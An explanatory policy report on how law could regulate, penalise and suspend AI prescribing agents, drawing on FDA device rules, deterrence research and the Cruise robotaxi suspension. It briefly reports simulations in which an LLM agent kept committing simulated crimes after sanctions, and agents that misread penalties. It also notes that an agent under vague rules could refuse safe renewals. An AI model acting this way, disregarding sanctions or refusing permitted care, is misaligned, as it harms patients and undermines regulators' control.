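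In phase two the prescription still carries a physician's name, but that physician has not seen the case. Doctronic could argue that the physician authorises these renewals in advance by adopting the protocol that the AI follows, much as doctors sign standing orders that let nurses give vaccines. That argument is reasonable for a short list of drugs and simple rules, but it gets weaker as the AI has to exercise more judgement. The contract does not support the argument either, since it protects a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber, and it is hard to say that such a physician has decided anything. Gerke thinks a lawful refill probably needs a human clinician who takes part in the decision. Steinbrook expects that Congress or the courts may have to settle whether a "practitioner" can be nonhuman.

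### What the FDA has said and done

In practice, whether AI prescribers are regulated as medical devices depends on the FDA. Gerke and her co-authors warn that if the agency does not act against Doctronic, "nothing will happen". According to Bressman, the FDA had not commented publicly on the Utah pilot by April 2026, and Doctronic said it had not been in touch with the agency. No enforcement action against any of Utah's pilots is known as of early December 2026. The agency may favour AI prescribers in principle. The technology site HRIM reports that it is backing ADVOCATE, a federal programme to build AI agents that prescribe medication.

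The FDA's main step so far is a discussion paper on generative AI devices, released on 18 August 2026. The agency's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The paper does not settle which AI functions are devices. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that some AI agents may fall outside device law. Utah's companies therefore still do not know whether they need authorisation.

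The paper does show how the agency might rank an AI prescriber. It places each function on two scales, described by Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One scale measures the harm that a wrong output could cause. The other measures how independently the software acts, and has four levels, which would apply to prescribing roughly like this:

| Level in the FDA's paper | What it could look like in prescribing |
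|---|---|
| Non-directive | The software shows a doctor the patient's risk of kidney damage |
| Action directing | It tells the doctor to renew lisinopril for 90 days |
| Action taking with professional supervision | It prepares the renewal and a doctor approves it, as in Doctronic's phase one |
| Fully autonomous | It sends the renewal to the pharmacy itself, as in phase two |

An agent that renewed blood thinners in phase two would score near the top of both scales, while one that prescribed only mild acne creams would score lower on harm.

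Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments before the comment period closed on 19 October, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The AMA has also called for oversight that matches the risk. Covington expects that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later.

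It is unclear whether the FDA has ever authorised a generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that was "generative AI-enabled". Yet in June the company UpDoc had announced clearance for what it described as the first medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*.

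The FDA cleared UpDoc's software for adults with type 2 diabetes in December 2025. Patients report their blood sugar by voice or chat, and the software tells them their next insulin dose. But FDA records show that a clinician sets the treatment plan and that fixed rules calculate the dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, notes that the public record identifies no language model and that the June announcement could concern a newer product.

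The two statements may be compatible. The FDA defined a generative AI device in an earlier document as one in which generative AI is "integral" to the output or functionality, so it may regard UpDoc's chat function as just an addition to a dose calculator. Either way, the clearance does not set a precedent for an agent that decides for itself whether a patient should stay on a drug.

### What device law would add

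Device law could have required Doctronic to produce evidence about refills, not only urgent care, before its first patient. The FDA's paper mentions one way to gather such evidence, called *shadow deployment*, in which software runs in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care.

Suppose a clinic ran a refill agent this way for 2,000 patients whose doctors had full medical records, while the agent had only pharmacy data and the patients' answers. If the agent would have renewed lisinopril for 30 people whose laboratory results showed failing kidneys, the company would learn that pharmacy data is not enough, and none of the 30 would have received a pill because of the agent's decision.

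A federal decision on safety would also apply nationally, although each state would still decide whether software may prescribe there. After release, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. But few incidents reach the FDA, so these reports could not replace regular retesting.

Review before sale is often less demanding than it sounds. The law review article *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) counts about 950 device approvals a quarter between 2016 and 2025. Roughly 750 of them came through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc took this route by comparing its software with an older insulin calculator. According to Innolitics, it got clearance in less than three months, without clinical testing. An agent that chose treatments by itself might have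 no predecessor and would then need a more demanding review. But once the FDA had authorised one, later companies could try to use it for comparison.

### Where device law fits badly

An AI system can be autonomous and still be authorised as a medical device. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) notes that the FDA has authorised LumineticsCore, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician. But LumineticsCore looks for one disease in one kind of image, while a general-purpose model accepts almost any question, so no laboratory can test all its inputs and outputs.

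The FDA's paper borrows from the supporters of licensing. The agency is considering a competency test "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated", according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The test would combine benchmarks of knowledge and safety with evidence from clinical use. The FDA would test the finished product for its stated purpose, whereas Bressman and his co-authors would license the base model. A refill service would be tested on refills, whatever else its model could do. This resembles Bergman's plan to license a system for a defined scope, so the device and licensing approaches partly overlap.

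Updates are harder to regulate. A company can agree a *predetermined change control plan* with the FDA, which lists the changes it may make without a new submission. UpDoc's plan requires every change to leave the fixed dosing rules intact. An agent whose decisions come from a language model has no equivalent fixed part, and the model's developer may change the model without the prescribing company's knowledge. The FDA has asked how companies could detect such changes, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on each model. The file would not authorise the model, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and the device company would still have to show that its own product was safe.

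Because so much can change after release, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It already does this in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real patients. A similar arrangement for AI prescribers would look a lot like Utah's sandbox and would give up much of what supporters want from device law. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has suggested such arrangements before but has been reluctant to adopt them.

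Authorisation is also weak evidence of how well a product works in a particular clinic. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that this is "not always happening". Academic medical centres like hers check AI tools themselves, but a patient who renews a prescription on his phone has no one to check the tool for him.

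### Liability for defective software

If the agent harms him anyway, he can sue. Saenz and colleagues explain that a developer may be liable for negligence if it designed or tested its system carelessly, for example by testing it on the same data it was trained on. A hospital could also sue for breach of contract if the system performed worse than the developer had promised.

Under *strict product liability*, a patient would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. The law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect means that one item differs from the intended design, which rarely happens with software because every copy is the same. But a man whose kidneys failed on lisinopril could argue that the design was defective because the agent renewed the drug without a recent kidney test.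 He could also argue that nobody warned him the system could not see his laboratory results. Many states would also require him to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that blocks renewal until the patient has had the test.

His main obstacle is that courts developed strict liability for physical goods and have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Doctronic's claim to be practising medicine could also be an obstacle, because if a court treated the renewal as a medical service, he might have to prove malpractice instead.

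Federal approval could make his case even harder. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, protects a manufacturer from most state-law claims that the approved device was unsafe. The less strict 510(k) route usually doesn't give this protection. A developer that won premarket approval for an AI prescriber could therefore escape many of the lawsuits meant to hold it accountable for defects.

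## Whether penalties can deter

A successful lawsuit compensates the injured patient and should also deter other companies from taking the same risk. Medical boards publish their orders against doctors like Dr Hale partly to deter others. With an AI prescriber, a state could penalise the agent itself or the people who build and run it. The agent probably has nothing to lose. A penalty can hurt a company, but the company may decide that the misconduct is worth the penalty.

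### The standard model

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual model of deterrence in 1968. A penalty deters someone when:

*chance of detection and punishment × size of the penalty > gain from the misconduct*

Suppose Dr Hale saves time worth $20,000 a year by not examining her opioid patients, and losing her licence would cost her $2 million in future income. The threat outweighs the gain only if she thinks her chance of losing the licence that year is above 1%. If she thinks it is 0.1%, her expected loss is $2,000, so she continues to skip the examinations.

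Doctors' average risk of prosecution or review has been low. Drug Policy Facts' *Prosecutions and Administrative Reviews Of Physicians For Offenses* quotes a count of 725 physicians who faced criminal charges or an administrative review over opioid prescribing between 1998 and 2006, which was one in 954 of the doctors treating patients. Careless prescribers ran a higher risk, but nobody knows how much higher. Dr Hale would have to guess her own risk, and the model depends on that guess. People respond more to the certainty of detection than to the severity of the punishment, as Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin note in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

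### How prescribers respond

Few researchers have measured what prosecuting prescribers achieves, according to *Estimating the impact of prescriber arrest on county-level opioid analgesic supply* (Allen, Caniglia and colleagues, 2021). The clearest evidence that doctors fear punishment comes from Medicare claims from 2002 to 2014. *Physician Deterrence from Fraud and Other Health Crimes* (Chen, Shin and Jena, 2019) used them to study physicians in organisations where the government had barred one doctor from billing public insurers. Physicians whose own billing suggested fraud began to submit fewer and smaller claims when prosecutors indicted the colleague, before the ban took effect. They had received no penalty, so fear of detection is the most likely explanation. However, the study covers only billing, so it does not show whether penalties deter careless prescribing, which a doctor can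 bill for honestly.

With opioids, it is harder to separate deterrence from removal. If the DEA shuts a clinic, prescribing in the county falls partly because the clinic has gone. *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, by Donahoe, covers 540 DEA enforcement actions against prescribers, pharmacies and distributors between 2006 and 2014. It separates the two effects for pharmacies by comparing the fall in a county's supply with the amount the closed pharmacy used to sell. The fall would have been smaller than that amount if customers had moved to other pharmacies. Instead, it averaged 146% of that amount, so for every 100 pills the closed pharmacy had sold, its competitors stopped selling another 46. Donahoe estimates that the 540 actions together prevented 5,948 deaths from drug poisoning, through removal and deterrence combined.

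The deterrent effect may not last. In a student thesis at the University of Virginia, Mathur estimated that arrests of physicians reduced the number of opioid pills prescribed by about 20%, but found no average effect in counties where the arrests came after 2010. By then, many of the riskiest prescribers may already have stopped.

Fear can also make doctors too cautious. Researchers interviewed opioid prescribers in West Virginia for *The DEA would come in and destroy you*, and some had cut back or stopped prescribing because they feared discipline. *Healthcare provider knowledge, beliefs, and attitudes regarding opioids for chronic non-cancer pain*, a systematic review, found the same reluctance in five studies with 70 providers, some of whom had watched colleagues lose their jobs. This reluctance also hurt patients who needed the drugs.

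Malpractice claims have a similarly blunt effect, making accused doctors more cautious with all their patients, whether or not they made a mistake. *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* tracked emergency physicians in Florida and found that after an allegation they oversaw 9% fewer discharges and their treatment cost 5% more per patient. The response was much the same when the accuser dropped the claim, and it extended to conditions unlike the one in dispute.

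Letters can change prescribing without any penalty. In San Diego County, the medical examiner wrote to clinicians who had prescribed opioids to a patient who later died of an overdose. The letter was meant to be supportive and included advice on safe prescribing, according to Psychiatric News (2018). In a randomised trial of 826 clinicians, those who received the letter reduced the opioids they prescribed by 9.7% relative to the control group over the next three months. *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) still found a 7.1% reduction at four to 12 months among 809 of them, although high-dose prescriptions no longer differed. According to *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*, the letters also led to safer prescribing of benzodiazepines, the class that includes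 Dr Hale's alprazolam.

The medical examiner did not threaten the clinicians, so this trial mainly measures the effect of information. But Doctor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may also have felt watched, or responded to an authority's instruction.

Comparing clinicians with their colleagues can also change their prescribing. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, another randomised trial, clinicians who saw how their opioid prescribing compared with their peers' were less likely to prescribe opioids to patients who were not already taking them.

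Prescribers respond to penalties, but also to a patient's death, comparison with colleagues and the sense that someone is watching. The same measures would work on an AI agent only if it had some equivalent of the motives behind these responses.

### Whether anyone can punish software

Many areas of law depend on what an actor intended. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that AI agents, at least current ones, do not have intentions as humans do. If liability required intent, a company could escape it by having software do the harmful act. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge AI by objective standards, which depend on how risky or reasonable the conduct was. Medicine already works largely this way, since a medical board can discipline a doctor for poor care without proving that the doctor meant harm.

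Ayres and Balkin argue that the people who design, deploy and use the software are the responsible actors, not the software itself. They think the law should make these people bear the cost of the risks they create, including the risk of choosing to use AI at all. On their view, penalising the software would leave the people who made those choices unpenalised.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to describe an AI's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents persist with goals and form strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. But they would attribute that conduct to people or companies too, and they see no need to make the AI a legal person.

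The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan also thinks legal personhood would not solve the problem. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she writes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. But an AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable person responsible for it.

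In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch consider cases in which an AI does something that would be a crime for a person, but nobody who built or used it has committed one. They argue that punishing the AI directly could be coherent in theory, and that it could deter others and express society's condemnation. But they conclude that it is not justified, because it could be costly and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to criminal laws that target people, possibly with wider civil liability.

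The case for punishing AI is even weaker in prescribing. Each of Utah's prescribing pilots has a company under contract and a physician's name on the prescription, so the state already has someone to hold responsible. It is also unclear what the punishment would be. An AI agent has no income to lose during a suspension, and a new copy of it will have no record of an earlier fine unless an engineer adds that record to its instructions.

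*Retraining* can change an agent's behaviour, but not by deterring it. If an agent keeps renewing lisinopril for patients with failing kidneys, its developer can score its answers and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers often call a low score a penalty. But a fine gives Dr Hale a reason to behave differently while leaving her as she was, whereas retraining replaces the model with one that behaves differently, whether or not the old one could have anticipated the change.

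Retraining also changes only one developer's model. If Doctronic retrained its agent, Legion Health's would stay the same. By contrast, when the board restricts Dr Hale's licence, other doctors who read about it have a reason to check their own records. A successful fix does reach every copy of the retrained agent at once, while penalties don't change every doctor's behaviour. But the company has to decide to pay for the fix, so the threat of a penalty still has to influence the people who run it.

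### Experiments with AI agents

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of threats and punishments, so an agent might respond to a penalty described in its instructions even if it has nothing to lose. Researchers have tested this in games and simulations.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a simulated town with ten agents, all running on a Grok model. The agents could work, vote and talk, but could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Some versions of the town had no enforcement. In others, a victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. The researchers told the agents truthfully how enforcement worked.

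In the first comparison, each version ran five times for three simulated days. The agents committed 191 crimes without enforcement and 267 with it. In a version where a signed record proved every valid report, they committed 260. But victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did.

The researchers then let agents report from anywhere. The share of crimes reported rose to about a third, and the agents received 57 sanctions over ten runs. After 49 of these, the sanctioned agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. Anchor was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

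The penalties were too weak to properly test whether penalties deter AI agents, so these results are not strong evidence that they don't. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was only about 69 points even if every report was proven. Under Becker's model, a calculating person would have kept offending too. The expected loss would have exceeded the gain only if victims had reported more than 38% of the crimes.

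The results for the other nine agents hint at deterrence. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it was certain. When proof was certain, the agents' instructions also said so, and that wording alone may have made the difference. The study used one model and short runs, and its authors designed the record system they tested.

Smaller experiments conflict with one another. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), groups of eight agents could copy one another's strategies. When the researchers gave a high number for the cost of punishment, all the agents adopted a cooperative strategy. When they gave no number, the defectors took over. Agents in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) often stopped contributing to a common pool in the last round. One explained that there were no more opportunities for "future cooperation or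 punishment". A person who cooperated only out of fear would reason the same way.

Other agents responded in ways that would make a regulator's threats unreliable:

- In preliminary tests for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless ones.
- In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that incurred low penalties in English often incurred high ones in Vietnamese. One model apparently misread the scale and maximised its penalties.
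- In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage did not reproduce the pattern seen in people.
- In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), humans punished other players more often than they rewarded them, while every model preferred rewards. The researchers doubted whether the models understood deterrence.

Many of these models are now out of date, and playing a game for points is very different from treating patients. Still, if a warning about fines made an agent safer in English but more careless in Vietnamese, a service with patients in both languages could not rely on the warning. The operator also writes the agent's instructions, so it decides whether to include a warning, and it should test the warning like any other instruction.

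Engineers can also block a forbidden act. No crimes occurred in a version of the simulated town that blocked every attempt. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a broader proposal to design AI agents to obey the law. Engineers could, for instance, prevent a prescribing agent from renewing lisinopril without a recent kidney test. This works for rules that software can check, but it is less useful for judgements such as whether a patient's new cough is a side effect.

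### When a fine is just a cost

Health care organisations respond to penalties. *Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care* examines a federal investigation of hospitals accused of billing Medicare for unnecessary heart defibrillators. The investigation reduced unnecessary implants by 22%, according to an estimate from Florida data. Nationally, the savings over ten years were $2.7 billion, nearly ten times the $280 million the hospitals paid in settlements. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis found a similar ratio, with $1.9 billion in settlements saving Medicare nearly $19 billion through deterrence.

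A company that runs an AI prescriber may respond differently. In an invented example, the company that processes 10,000 renewals a day charges $4 for each, which brings in $14.6 million a year. It could buy patients' laboratory results for $1 per renewal, or $3.65 million a year. Without them, ten renewals a day, or 3,650 a year, are dangerous. The state fines the company $10,000 for each dangerous renewal it discovers. The company operates in ten states, and its owners value the business in each at $10 million.

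| Threat | Expected cost per year | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, if the state discovers 0.5% of dangerous renewals | About $180,000 | Skip the laboratory results |
| Fines, if the state discovers 10% | $3.65 million | Either; the costs are equal |
| 5% chance of losing one state | $500,000 | Skip the laboratory results |
| 5% chance of losing all ten states | $5 million | Buy the laboratory results |

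The first row uses the FDA's estimate of the share of device incidents that are reported. At that rate, the fine is a small business expense. To change the company's decision, the state would have to either raise the fine to more than $200,000 per case or keep it at $10,000 and discover more than 10% of the dangerous renewals. Losing the whole market is a much stronger threat, even at a low probability, because the company loses all its future income as well as the money it saved. Whether removal would also protect patients from the agent is a separate question.

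Competition makes the small fine even less of a deterrent. The company could charge $5 and pay for the laboratory results, but a rival that skipped them could keep its price at $4.

The table also assumes that the company can pay. Under *limited liability*, shareholders normally lose only what they have invested, even if the company owes far more. If the company has $2 million in the bank and nothing else a creditor could sell, a $50 million fine would deter its owners no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Owners could exploit this by putting the riskiest service into a subsidiary with very little money.

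The malpractice cover that Utah requires makes an injured patient more likely to be compensated. It also deters the company if the insurer charges more for an agent that cannot see laboratory results. But a new kind of service has little claims history, so the insurer may not know how much more to charge. Malpractice cover is designed for patients' claims and may not pay a state's fines.

The company's investors may want it to take the risk. A venture capital fund invests in many young companies and expects most of them to fail. Suppose a fund has invested $5 million in this one. A cautious launch has a 10% chance of making the fund's share worth $100 million, so it is worth $10 million on average. A fast launch without laboratory results has only an 8% chance of success, because regulators might shut the company down, but success would make the share worth $200 million. The fast launch is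 therefore worth $16 million on average.

The fund does better with the fast launch, although the company is more likely to fail. If the company fails, the fund loses the same $5 million whether the cause was a fine or a lack of customers. Dr Hale cannot spread her risk this way, because she has one career. The founders' situation is closer to hers, since most of their wealth and reputation may depend on one company. A large health system such as Intermountain also has more to lose than a new company, because a scandal over AI refills could hurt its hospitals.

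Strong penalties can also provoke resistance. After the DEA actions that Donahoe studied, several affected companies spent millions of dollars lobbying Congress to limit the agency's powers. Congress then raised the standard of proof for shutting down drug distributors.

### What would have to be true

For penalties to deter unsafe AI prescribing, regulators would first have to find dangerous renewals without waiting for complaints. This could be easier than it was with Dr Hale, who kept thin notes, because Doctronic's contract requires a log of every decision point. A state could compare a sample of those logs with patients' later hospital records. But the logs only help if someone uses them. In the simulated town, a signed record of every action made no meaningful difference to crime until the researchers connected it to enforcement.

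The penalty would also have to grow with the gain. A fixed fine that deters a company with 1,000 patients may not deter one with a million. Fines charged for each dangerous renewal, or set as a share of revenue, grow with the business. States could also agree that serious misconduct in one state would put a company's permission at risk in the others, as already happens with doctors. To stop owners from avoiding liability through a company with no assets, states could require enough capital or insurance to cover the harm the company might cause.

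For a penalty to deter, someone with the power to change the agent would have to feel the loss. If the fine comes out of investors' money and the manager who rejected the laboratory results still gets a bonus for growth, the next manager will probably make the same choice. Whether the law should hold that manager personally liable depends on how it divides liability between the people and companies involved.

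Finally, the company would have to know which renewals the state will punish. A rule that requires a kidney test within the past year before lisinopril is renewed is clear enough to build into the software. If the rule is vague and the penalty is severe, the company may become more cautious with every patient, as Florida's accused emergency physicians did. Its agent would then refuse safe renewals as well as dangerous ones, and some patients would run out of their blood pressure drugs.

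## Whether suspension and revocation can stop a dangerous AI prescriber

Removing a prescriber protects patients even when no penalty would deter that prescriber. If a board revokes Dr Hale's licence, she can no longer write prescriptions, whether or not she has learned anything. With an AI prescriber, the state first has to decide what to remove, and then has to keep the same system from coming back under another name.

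### How well removal works on doctors

A small group of doctors accounts for a large share of malpractice claims, so removing them from practice could in principle protect many patients. Studdert (2019), in *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims*, linked the National Practitioner Data Bank to Medicare billing records for 480,894 physicians aged 35 to 65. From 2003 to 2015, 89% had no paid claims, while the 2.3% with two or more accounted for 38.9% of all paid claims.

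Most of that small group stayed in practice. Physicians with five or more paid claims were more likely to leave medicine than colleagues with none, but 92.8% of them stayed. That is probably a yearly figure, because Studdert compared each year with the next. If it held for five years, about 69% would still be treating patients. Physicians in this group also had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice, where no colleague sees their work. Boards had no reason to remove all of them, because a paid claim does not prove incompetence and surgeons face more claims than most doctors. But the risk of further claims rises with the number a physician already has.

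Boards seldom use their strongest sanction, and some of the doctors they leave in practice offend again. *Physician Discipline* (Arnhart, Wenghofer and colleagues, 2023) followed 4,061 physicians who received their first sanction, such as probation or a restriction, between 2011 and 2015. Within five years, 35% had received another. Washington State's medical commission reported a much lower rate in *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022). Of 975 physicians and physician assistants disciplined between 2008 and 2020, 6.8% were disciplined again. But that study included informal settlements, and the most recently disciplined clinicians had little time to offend again before it ended.

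In Washington, 48% of the repeat sanctions were imposed because the doctor had not complied with an earlier order. The process was also slow. Among the repeat offenders, the first sanction came an average of 7.3 years after a complaint, and the second sanction came an average of 565 days after a later complaint.

Remedial courses may reduce reoffending. About 27% of the physicians whom boards sent on a course offended again, compared with about 40% of the others, as calculated from figures in Arnhart and colleagues. The gap remained after adjustment for several differences between the physicians, but boards may have chosen courses for those they thought most likely to improve.

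A doctor can also lose one permission and keep the rest. In *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them*, Levine, Oshel and Wolfe found from Data Bank records that hospitals revoked or restricted the privileges of 10,672 physicians between 1990 and 2009. Only 45% of these physicians also had a state licensing action. Fierce Healthcare describes a newspaper investigation that identified at least 500 physicians whom one state had disciplined or barred and who practised in another with a clean licence.

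Such cases seem to be exceptions, since Studdert found that physicians with many claims were no more likely to move than other physicians. He thinks the Data Bank is probably part of the reason.

The best evidence that removal works comes from opioids, where about 1% of prescribing doctors accounted for nearly half of all doses. Soliman (2025), in *Disrupting drug markets*, estimated the effect of federal actions against doctors who overprescribed, using differences in when and where the actions occurred. There were about 200 such actions between 2006 and 2014. Each reduced opioid dispensing in the county by 10%. The fall grew over time, and dispensing in nearby areas did not make up for it. Donahoe's wider study of DEA actions found that shipments to the average affected county fell by 20% for three years.

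By contrast, when the authorities shut a pharmacy, increased dispensing a little further away offset the local fall, according to Soliman's *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (American Economic Association, 2025). Donahoe found no such shift among pharmacies within the same county, so customers may have travelled further.

An AI prescriber could resemble the pharmacies more than the doctors, because its patients can open a rival's website in a minute, and the rival may use the same language model.

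### What the order would remove

Suppose a company's refill agent runs on a language model that another firm built, and three rival refill services use that model too. The agent keeps renewing lisinopril for patients with failing kidneys. When a patient's record holds many years of tests, the model sometimes takes an old kidney result for the latest one. The state could aim its order at four targets:

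| Target | What stops | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agent on version 4.1 | The same agent on version 4.2, which may have the same fault |
| Product | The refill service | The company's other services on the same model |
| Operator | Everything the company offers patients | The three rivals, or a new company with the same owners |
| Every product built on the model | All four refill services | Services on other models |

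The right target depends on the cause. If the company had written bad instructions for the agent, stopping the company's refill service would be enough. If managers had hidden reports of harm, the state should remove the operator, because those managers might do the same with their next product. Here the model itself misreads records, so only the widest order would stop every dangerous renewal. That order would also stop a rival whose patients were safe because it had added a simple rule to check the date of each test.

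The state will rarely know the cause of the harm on the first day. It could sensibly start by suspending the service that caused the harm and giving every other operator on the same model a few days to test for the fault. It could then suspend any service that failed the test or whose operator refused to run it.

The Cicero Institute's model act lets the director suspend a licence if data show "model drift", meaning that the system performs worse than it did at licensing. But each company holds its own licence, so suspending one would not stop a rival that uses the same base model. A licence for the base model itself, as Bressman and his co-authors propose, would cover every service built on it.

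### How a suspended system could return

If the state suspends version 4.1 by name, the company could change one line of the agent's instructions, call the result 4.2 and put it into use the next day. Its owners could also close the company and sell the system to a new one with no disciplinary record. Dr Hale cannot escape her record in these ways, because her Data Bank file follows her to any employer or state.

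AI products have no equivalent file. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, note that the FDA picks out AI devices by hand and that these devices have no code of their own for tracking. They cite a proposal to speed up recalls with unique device identifiers, numbers that let regulators trace a product after its sale. For an AI prescriber, a single number would not be enough. The state would need a record of:

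- the company and its main owners;
- the service, under a number that survives a change of name;
- the version of the language model, and who built it;
- the instructions, fixed rules and data sources in use on each date.

If every prescription carried a number linked to this record, pharmacies' software could reject any prescription from a suspended version, even if the company ignored the suspension order.

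The record would show that a system had changed, but not whether the change mattered. A *hash* is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but changing one character gives a completely different hash, so a company can make a faulty system look new with a trivial edit.

The state would learn more by testing the system's behaviour. It could run the successor on the cases that the old version got wrong, and on new cases of the same kind, since the company might have patched only the known ones. Until the successor passed, the state would treat it as the same AI. The burden of proof would be on the company, much as the DEA requires a doctor with proven misconduct to show why the agency can trust her.

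The Cicero Institute's act requires part of such a record. A company must keep an unalterable "Clinical Logic Snapshot" of every version it uses, including the model's internal numbers, decision rules and instructions. It must keep each snapshot for two years so that an auditor can replay what the system did for a particular patient.

However, the act exempts components that the company cannot access, and gives other firms' general-purpose language models as an example. In the lisinopril case, the fault lies in such a model. An auditor could read the company's instructions but might be unable to replay the decision, especially if the developer had since retired the model. States could narrow this gap by requiring the operator to log the exact model version and to use only developers that keep old versions available for audit.

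The act is also weak on new companies. It withholds automatic recognition of another state's licence from applicants that are not in good standing or face disciplinary action, but a newly formed company has no such history. Anyone who owns at least 10% of the applicant must pass a criminal background check, but the act does not require the check to cover whether that person ran a service that lost its licence.

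An agent's FDA clearance could even help its successor get cleared. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) warns that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next through the comparisons used in the 510(k) route. If nobody had tested the first agent on long medical records, its successor could have the same undetected weakness.

### How many patients an error reaches

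Even a suspension or revocation order directed at the right target comes too late for some patients. Suppose a doctor writes 2,000 prescription renewals a year and an AI system issues a million. If both make a harmful error in 1% of renewals, and each error harms a different patient, the doctor harms 20 patients a year and the AI system harms 10,000.

| Time before suspension | Patients harmed by the doctor | Patients harmed by the AI |
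|---|---|---|
| One day | Probably none | About 27 |
| 30 days | About 2 | About 830 |
| 565 days, Washington's average for a second sanction | About 31 | About 15,500 |

The AI is no more dangerous to any one patient than the doctor is, and 500 such doctors issuing a million renewals between them would harm just as many people. But during a procedure that takes months, one doctor can harm only a limited number of patients, while the AI could harm thousands. A state would therefore need the power to suspend the AI before holding a hearing. Utah already has a stronger power, since its AI office can end a pilot at any time.

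The AI's scale also has advantages, because one order can stop every copy on the same day. To stop the 500 doctors, boards would have to open 500 cases, and some of the doctors would move, appeal or break the terms of their orders. One repair can also reach every copy of the AI, whereas remedial courses would have to work on each doctor separately, and about a quarter of the doctors whom boards send on courses offend again.

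The AI's errors should be easier to find, too. If 1% of renewals contain a harmful error, an auditor who checks 300 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The doctor takes about 55 days to write 300 renewals, while the AI issues that many in under three hours. This speed only helps if the auditor can recognise the error from the record. If the harm appears as kidney damage six weeks later, the AI will have issued about 115,000 more renewals by then.

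A repair can spread a new fault as fast as it removes the old one. Companies can limit the spread by releasing each new version to a few patients first. If only 5% of patients used the new version in its first month, a fault with the same 1% error rate would harm about 40 people instead of 830. A state could make staged release of all new versions, including repairs, a condition of every permit.

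### Driverless cars in California

California has already had to take an autonomous system off the road. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues manufacturers separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and public use.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

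The order stopped every driverless Cruise car in the state, 22 days after the crash. The DMV had no power over Cruise's cars elsewhere, which stopped because Cruise itself paused driverless operations nationwide two days after the order. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change their software.

Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver, because the DMV had suspended only the permits for driving without one. A state could likewise immediately stop an AI from prescribing autonomously but let it keep preparing renewals for a physician to approve. Nolla Health's agreement in Utah already provides for this after a severe adverse event.

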